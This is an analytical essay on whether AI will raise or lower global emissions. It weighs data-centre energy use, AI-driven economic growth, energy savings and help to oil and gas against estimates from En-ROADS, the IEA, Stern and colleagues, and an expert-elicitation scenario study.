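Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that without stronger climate policies, faster growth and cheaper energy use could cancel out the emissions AI helps to avoid. John Sterman, a management professor at MIT, and his colleagues have built their framework into En-ROADS, an online simulator of the economy, energy use and climate up to 2100. It calculates data centres' emissions as:

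*emissions = population × output per person × computing per unit of output × energy per unit of computing × carbon intensity*

Climate Interactive, which develops En-ROADS with MIT, describes five feedbacks that change these terms over time:

- As people use more AI, they find new uses for it, so computing per unit of output rises.
- Experience makes computing cheaper, and people respond by using more of it.
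- The cost of data centres limits how many companies build, but the limit weakens as costs fall.
- Experience also reduces the energy each calculation takes.
- AI makes other industries more productive, which raises output and therefore energy use across the economy.

Users choose how strong each feedback is. Suppose energy per calculation falls by 20% each time computing capacity doubles. Each doubling would then raise electricity use by 60%, because there would be twice as many calculations and each would take 80% as much energy. At that rate, efficiency gains from experience slow the growth in electricity use but can't reverse it.

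AI's boost to economic growth is set to zero by default. Climate Interactive explains that its standard growth projections already reflect past gains from computing, and that economists disagree on the size and timing of any extra gain from AI. The default settings therefore leave out the effect that most worries Sterman and Turliuk.

With those settings, data centres use about 810 TWh in 2026 and nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100. The 2026 figure looks too high, since it is 67% above the IEA's estimate for 2025, but use then grows slowly, at under 3% a year. Emissions rise from roughly 0.4 billion tonnes a year to just over 1.25 billion. They grow much less than electricity use because the grid gets cleaner.

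### What a 25% larger economy would do to the climate

Data centres add roughly 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the En-ROADS climate model, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger and governments adopt no new climate policies, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. The extra growth would then cause about three times as much warming as the data centres.

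Sterman uses electric cars to explain how saving money can lead to more emissions. A household with an electric car might save thousands of dollars a year on fuel and maintenance, then spend the money on a trip to Disney World. The trip could produce more emissions than the car avoided.

The direct effect may be smaller than 0.1°C. Data centres' baseline emissions total about 60 billion tonnes by 2100. A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 60 billion would add about 0.03°C. Walsh, in *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, gives only an approximate figure, "on the order of" a tenth of a degree. A small direct effect also explains why cutting AI's energy intensity to a quarter barely changes warming in the simulator.

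AI-driven growth would cause less warming in a world with cleaner energy. Sterman and Turliuk add that growth to the En-ROADS baseline, which reaches 3.3°C by 2100. bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) reports that the highest of seven new scenarios for climate research reaches the same level. Sterman thinks strong policies could keep warming below 2°C even if AI transforms the economy.

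### Why the IEA expects a small effect by 2035

The IEA says in its summary that AI-led growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. In its detailed analysis the range is narrower. Economic output would be 1.3% to 3.8% higher and energy demand 0.9% to 2.6% higher, an increase of 6 to 19 exajoules (one exajoule, or EJ, is about 278 TWh). The low end is close to Britain's present energy demand and the high end is close to Japan's.

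The analysis began with experiments in which AI typically cut the time for writing, programming, customer support and similar tasks by 15% to 50%. (The IEA lists a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues as a 19% speed-up, but it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI.) The OECD estimated how much of each country's economy consists of such tasks and how quickly firms might adopt AI, then calculated how the gains would spread through trade between industries and countries. The IEA put the extra output into its energy models for each major economy.

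Energy demand rises less than output because AI mostly helps knowledge-intensive services in rich countries. In advanced economies, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while output per person has grown by a quarter. At the top of the IEA's range, AI-led growth stops total energy use in those countries from falling. In emerging and developing economies, energy use grows by 16% by 2035 instead of 13%.

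Sterman and Turliuk's 25% and the IEA's 3.8% differ mainly in time horizon. If AI kept adding 3.8% to output every decade, it would make the world economy 25% larger after about 60 years. At the bottom of the IEA's range, though, reaching 25% would take over 170 years.

The table applies the IEA's ratio of extra energy to extra output, about 0.68, and the En-ROADS ratio of 0.3°C for a 25% boost. It assumes that both ratios stay fixed and that the boost does not grow further. The first and third rows use estimates the IEA cites. The first row applies the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate to the whole world.

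| Estimate | Boost to output | Extra energy demand | Extra warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 0.9–1.6% | 0.6–1.1% | 0.01–0.02°C |
| OECD, by 2035 | 1.3–3.8% | 0.9–2.6% | 0.02–0.05°C |
| Goldman Sachs, over ten years | 7% | 5% | 0.08°C |
| Sterman and Turliuk's test | 25% | 17% | 0.3°C |

On these figures, AI would have to enlarge the world economy by about 8% before the extra growth caused as much warming as the 0.1°C from data centres. If the direct effect is nearer 0.03°C, an increase of 2% or 3% would be enough.

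In the IEA's figures for 2035, economic growth from AI adds 6 to 19 EJ of energy use, more than the 1,193 TWh (4.3 EJ) that data centres use in the Base Case. At the bottom of the range the two effects could be about equal, because the 4.3 EJ counts only electricity, and power plants burn more energy as fuel than they deliver as electricity.

The remaining disagreement is about sectors and policy. En-ROADS spreads the productivity gain across the economy, whereas the IEA concentrates it in sectors where extra output needs relatively little energy. The IEA also finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-led growth does. This is consistent with Sterman and Turliuk, who warn about what happens if policies stay weak.

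### How much energy AI could save

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 EJ a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. Better control of production could cut energy costs in heavy industries such as steel and aluminium by 3% to 10%. AI could also save energy by managing heating and cooling in buildings and planning transport routes.

These numbers come from documented cases, but the IEA had to extrapolate from individual sites to whole industries. Companies that publish results are probably those for which AI worked well. Reaching the full saving would also require fast adoption in places that lack digital equipment, skills or data. Open-data policies, for example, cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

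Cheaper energy services could also increase demand. Wilson, Krey and colleagues, in *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, criticise the IEA's public database of AI applications for relying heavily on industry examples and largely ignoring the extra demand these applications cause. For instance, a program that reduces fuel use per delivery may also make more deliveries profitable.

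The IEA warns against adding its estimates together, because some are much less certain than others. A rough total still shows how much depends on the savings. In 2035, growth would add 6 to 19 EJ and data centres about 3 to 6 EJ, while AI applications would save 14 EJ, the IEA's rounded figure. The net effect would be anywhere from a saving of 5 EJ to an increase of 11 EJ. If companies achieved only half the savings, energy use would rise by between 2 and 18 EJ. (These figures mix electricity, fuel and final energy, so they are approximate.)

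### The estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are much more optimistic. They estimate that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 in just three sectors:

| Sector | What AI does | Emissions avoided (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Gets more electricity from wind and solar farms | 1.8 |
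| Meat and dairy | Makes alternative proteins tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increases sharing and makes electric cars more attractive | 0.5–0.6 |

To estimate adoption, they rated each low-carbon product on whether it is affordable, attractive and easy to obtain. They matched the scores to S-shaped curves based on how similar technologies had spread, then compared 2035 with and without AI's help. For power, most of the gain comes from better use of wind and solar farms, because those technologies are already popular.

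Stern and colleagues conclude that the emissions savings from AI would outweigh the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes that data centres would emit. Their estimate for data centres is, if anything, too high, since the IEA now expects about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035, but their estimate of the savings is doubtful.

The power estimate assumes that AI can raise the output of wind and solar farms, relative to their capacity, by up to 20%. If the extra electricity replaced coal and gas power that emits 600 g/kWh, avoiding 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions would take 3,000 TWh a year. Better forecasts can reduce the hours when operators switch off wind turbines, but they don't increase the amount of wind. Stern and colleagues' examples include a Google DeepMind system that raised the economic value of wind power by 20%, which is different from producing 20% more electricity.

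The food estimate depends on what people choose to eat. In the most ambitious case, alternative proteins take 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI's help. That would be a very fast change in diet, and even if AI helps find a suitable protein, people may not buy it.

Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects and any help AI gives to polluting industries, so their result is closer to an estimate of potential savings than a forecast. They also leave out savings in other sectors, which could make the total too low. Their data are not public, and five of the eight researchers work only for Systemiq, a company that invests in and advises on climate projects. In a statement published by LSE, Stern warned that commercial incentives to use AI for these purposes may be weak without government action.

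Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* puts the emissions reduction in the IEA's savings case at about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than half of Stern and colleagues' lowest estimate. The two estimates cover different activities, and the IEA's excludes changes in diet.

Much of the emissions saving might not need the data centres that companies are now building. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) separates generative AI, which produces text and images, from older kinds of AI when assessing the industry's climate claims. Thermostats that learn a household's habits and programs that forecast wind output can use small, specialised models. People could have these benefits without the boom in chatbots and agents, so subtracting all of them from the boom's emissions is misleading.

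### Whether AI helps oil and gas more than renewables

AI also helps fossil fuel producers. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by about 30% and increase recoverable oil reserves by 8% to 20%, according to the IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*.

In *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Enable More CO₂ Emissions than They Avoid* (2026), Will Alpine and colleagues modelled a world economy in which AI makes both fossil fuels and renewables cheaper to produce. In the model, emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. To keep emissions level, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improved oil and gas.

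Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that, across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI did not benefit fossil fuels. A carbon price reduced the increase, but emissions still rose by about 0.7 billion tonnes a year at $80 a tonne and 0.1 billion at $308, according to *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*.

Two of the study's researchers, Will and Holly Alpine, run a campaign against the use of AI in oil production, though the study passed peer review. A bigger weakness is that the model leaves out breakthroughs such as fusion power or cheap long-term energy storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised on the study, doubts that anyone could predict such breakthroughs well enough to model them.

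Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, found only a marginal effect by 2050 when they modelled a 10% cut in the cost of extracting unconventional oil and gas and a 3% increase in conventional reserves. Those changes are much smaller than the Goldman Sachs estimates, which could explain part of the difference in results. The results also depend on how much consumption is assumed to rise when fuel gets cheaper. If oil from a new field mostly replaces oil from other fields, it adds little to emissions.

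Cheaper clean technology can have the same problem. Sterman tested a future in which AI helped halve the cost of new nuclear plants. The new plants replaced many coal and gas plants but also took the place of wind and solar farms, so the climate benefit was negligible.

### What 17 experts expect by 2040

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* combines most of these effects. Its researchers interviewed five experts and held workshops and surveys with 12 others to produce numbers for a model of the world's energy system. They used the 20th and 80th percentiles of the answers as the low and high values. With so few people, the views of two or three could change the high values greatly.

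The researchers combined the values into four scenarios. "AI Flop" assumes AI has little effect. "AI Race" assumes rapid progress in both clean and polluting activities. The other two differ in whether people use AI in ways that help the climate. The percentages below are the changes AI would cause by 2040.

| Assumption | AI Flop | Climate-aligned AI | Climate-misaligned AI | AI Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
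| AI's electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | 530 | 530 | 2,309 | 2,309 |
| AI's electricity use in 2040 (TWh) | 995 | 995 | 8,311 | 8,311 |
| Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +5.2% | +5.2% | +11.0% | +55.3% |
| Cost of passenger transport | −7.1% | −52.1% | −7.1% | −52.1% |
| Demand for passenger transport | No change | −16.3% | +80.7% | +80.7% |
| Cost of renewables | −1.7% | −40.2% | −1.7% | −40.2% |
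| Cost of nuclear power | −0.65% | −18.5% | −0.65% | −18.5% |
| Cost of carbon capture and storage | No change | −38.1% | No change | −38.1% |

The scenarios also differ in where AI gets its power. In AI Flop, all of it comes from the grid, and in Climate-aligned AI, all of it comes directly from renewables. In Climate-misaligned AI, fossil fuel plants supply 45% directly and the grid supplies the rest. In AI Race, 55% comes from the grid, 25% directly from renewables, and 10% each from dedicated nuclear and fossil fuel plants.

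According to the study's abstract, cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 range from 1.4% lower to 11% higher than in a world without AI's effects. The lowest result presumably comes from the Climate-aligned AI scenario, and the highest from AI Race or Climate-misaligned AI. If the world would otherwise emit about 38 billion tonnes a year for 15 years, AI's effects would range from cutting emissions by 8 billion tonnes to adding 63 billion.

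### Why emissions could rise much more than they fall

AI's own electricity use probably accounts for less than half of the 11% increase. If that use rises linearly from 150 TWh in 2025 to the high value for 2030, and then to the high value for 2040, AI would consume about 59,000 TWh over the period. Generating all of that from gas at 400 g/kWh would emit about 24 billion tonnes, or 4% of the world total.

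Travel could account for nearly as much. Stern and colleagues report that cars and other light road vehicles emitted 3.2 billion tonnes in 2023. If AI gradually raised demand for travel by 80.7% and emissions rose in proportion, these vehicles would emit an extra 19 billion tonnes by 2040, or 3.4% of the world total. The 16.3% fall in demand in the Climate-aligned AI scenario would save only about 4 billion tonnes. Wilson and colleagues also found that transport, particularly passenger cars, made the largest difference between digital futures that help the climate and those that harm it.

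The experts' answers are therefore skewed towards higher emissions before anyone runs the model. In their answers, the largest rise in travel is five times the largest fall. AI also always makes fossil fuel extraction more efficient and always uses electricity, so neither effect can reduce emissions below the baseline.

The study's end date also affects its result. Electricity use and extra travel raise emissions as soon as they occur, but a 40% fall in the cost of renewables by 2040 can't affect solar farms built in 2030. Many of the benefits would come after the period the study counts. Sterman and Turliuk call the early emissions a "carbon debt". Even if AI later cut emissions by the same amount, the planet would have been warmer in the meantime, and melted ice sheets would not quickly return.

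The 11% increase also looks too high. The 2,309 TWh assumed for 2030 is about five times what the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use. Halving AI's electricity use throughout would lower the increase by about two percentage points if gas supplied the power. The 80.7% rise in travel would require people to spend much more time in vehicles, or many more vehicles to travel empty.

Climate-aligned AI also includes a questionable assumption, that people travel less even though passenger transport costs about half as much. That could happen if cities favoured shared vehicles and charged for road use, but cheaper travel alone would normally make people travel more. Renewable costs fall as much as in AI Race, with about an eighth of the electricity use in 2040, so the scenario's benefits depend more on how people use AI than on how much they use it.

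### The balance in each future

If AI proved a bubble, its indirect effects would probably be small. Firms would gain little productivity from AI, though they could keep using the specialised tools that save energy, and oil companies could keep using their own specialised tools. A crash that caused a recession would also reduce energy use for a time. AI Flop is the experts' closest scenario to this one, but it assumes that AI's electricity use keeps growing.

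The IEA's estimates are the best available for the lasting-technology future. Growth and data centres together could add about 9 to 25 EJ of energy use by 2035, against potential savings of 14 EJ. The result depends on how many firms achieve the savings and whether they spend the money they save on something that uses more energy. Emissions could still fall if the extra energy came from clean sources.

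If AI proves transformative, its indirect effects would almost certainly be larger than the data centres' own footprint, but nobody can say with confidence whether they would raise or lower emissions. The IEA cites a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which artificial general intelligence raises economic growth to 18% a year. In under two years, an economy growing that fast would be 25% larger than one growing at 3%. If output eventually doubled and energy demand rose at the IEA's ratio, the world would need over 400 EJ more a year. By comparison, if AI's electricity demand grew by 50% a year, it would use 26,800 TWh, or 96 EJ, in 2040.

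The IEA's ratio might be too low for such a future, because it reflects growth in office work, and robots and factories would use far more energy. But AI that sped up research that much might also make clean power much cheaper. AI's effect on emissions would then depend on whether people could replace existing power plants, vehicles and factories as quickly as the economy grew.
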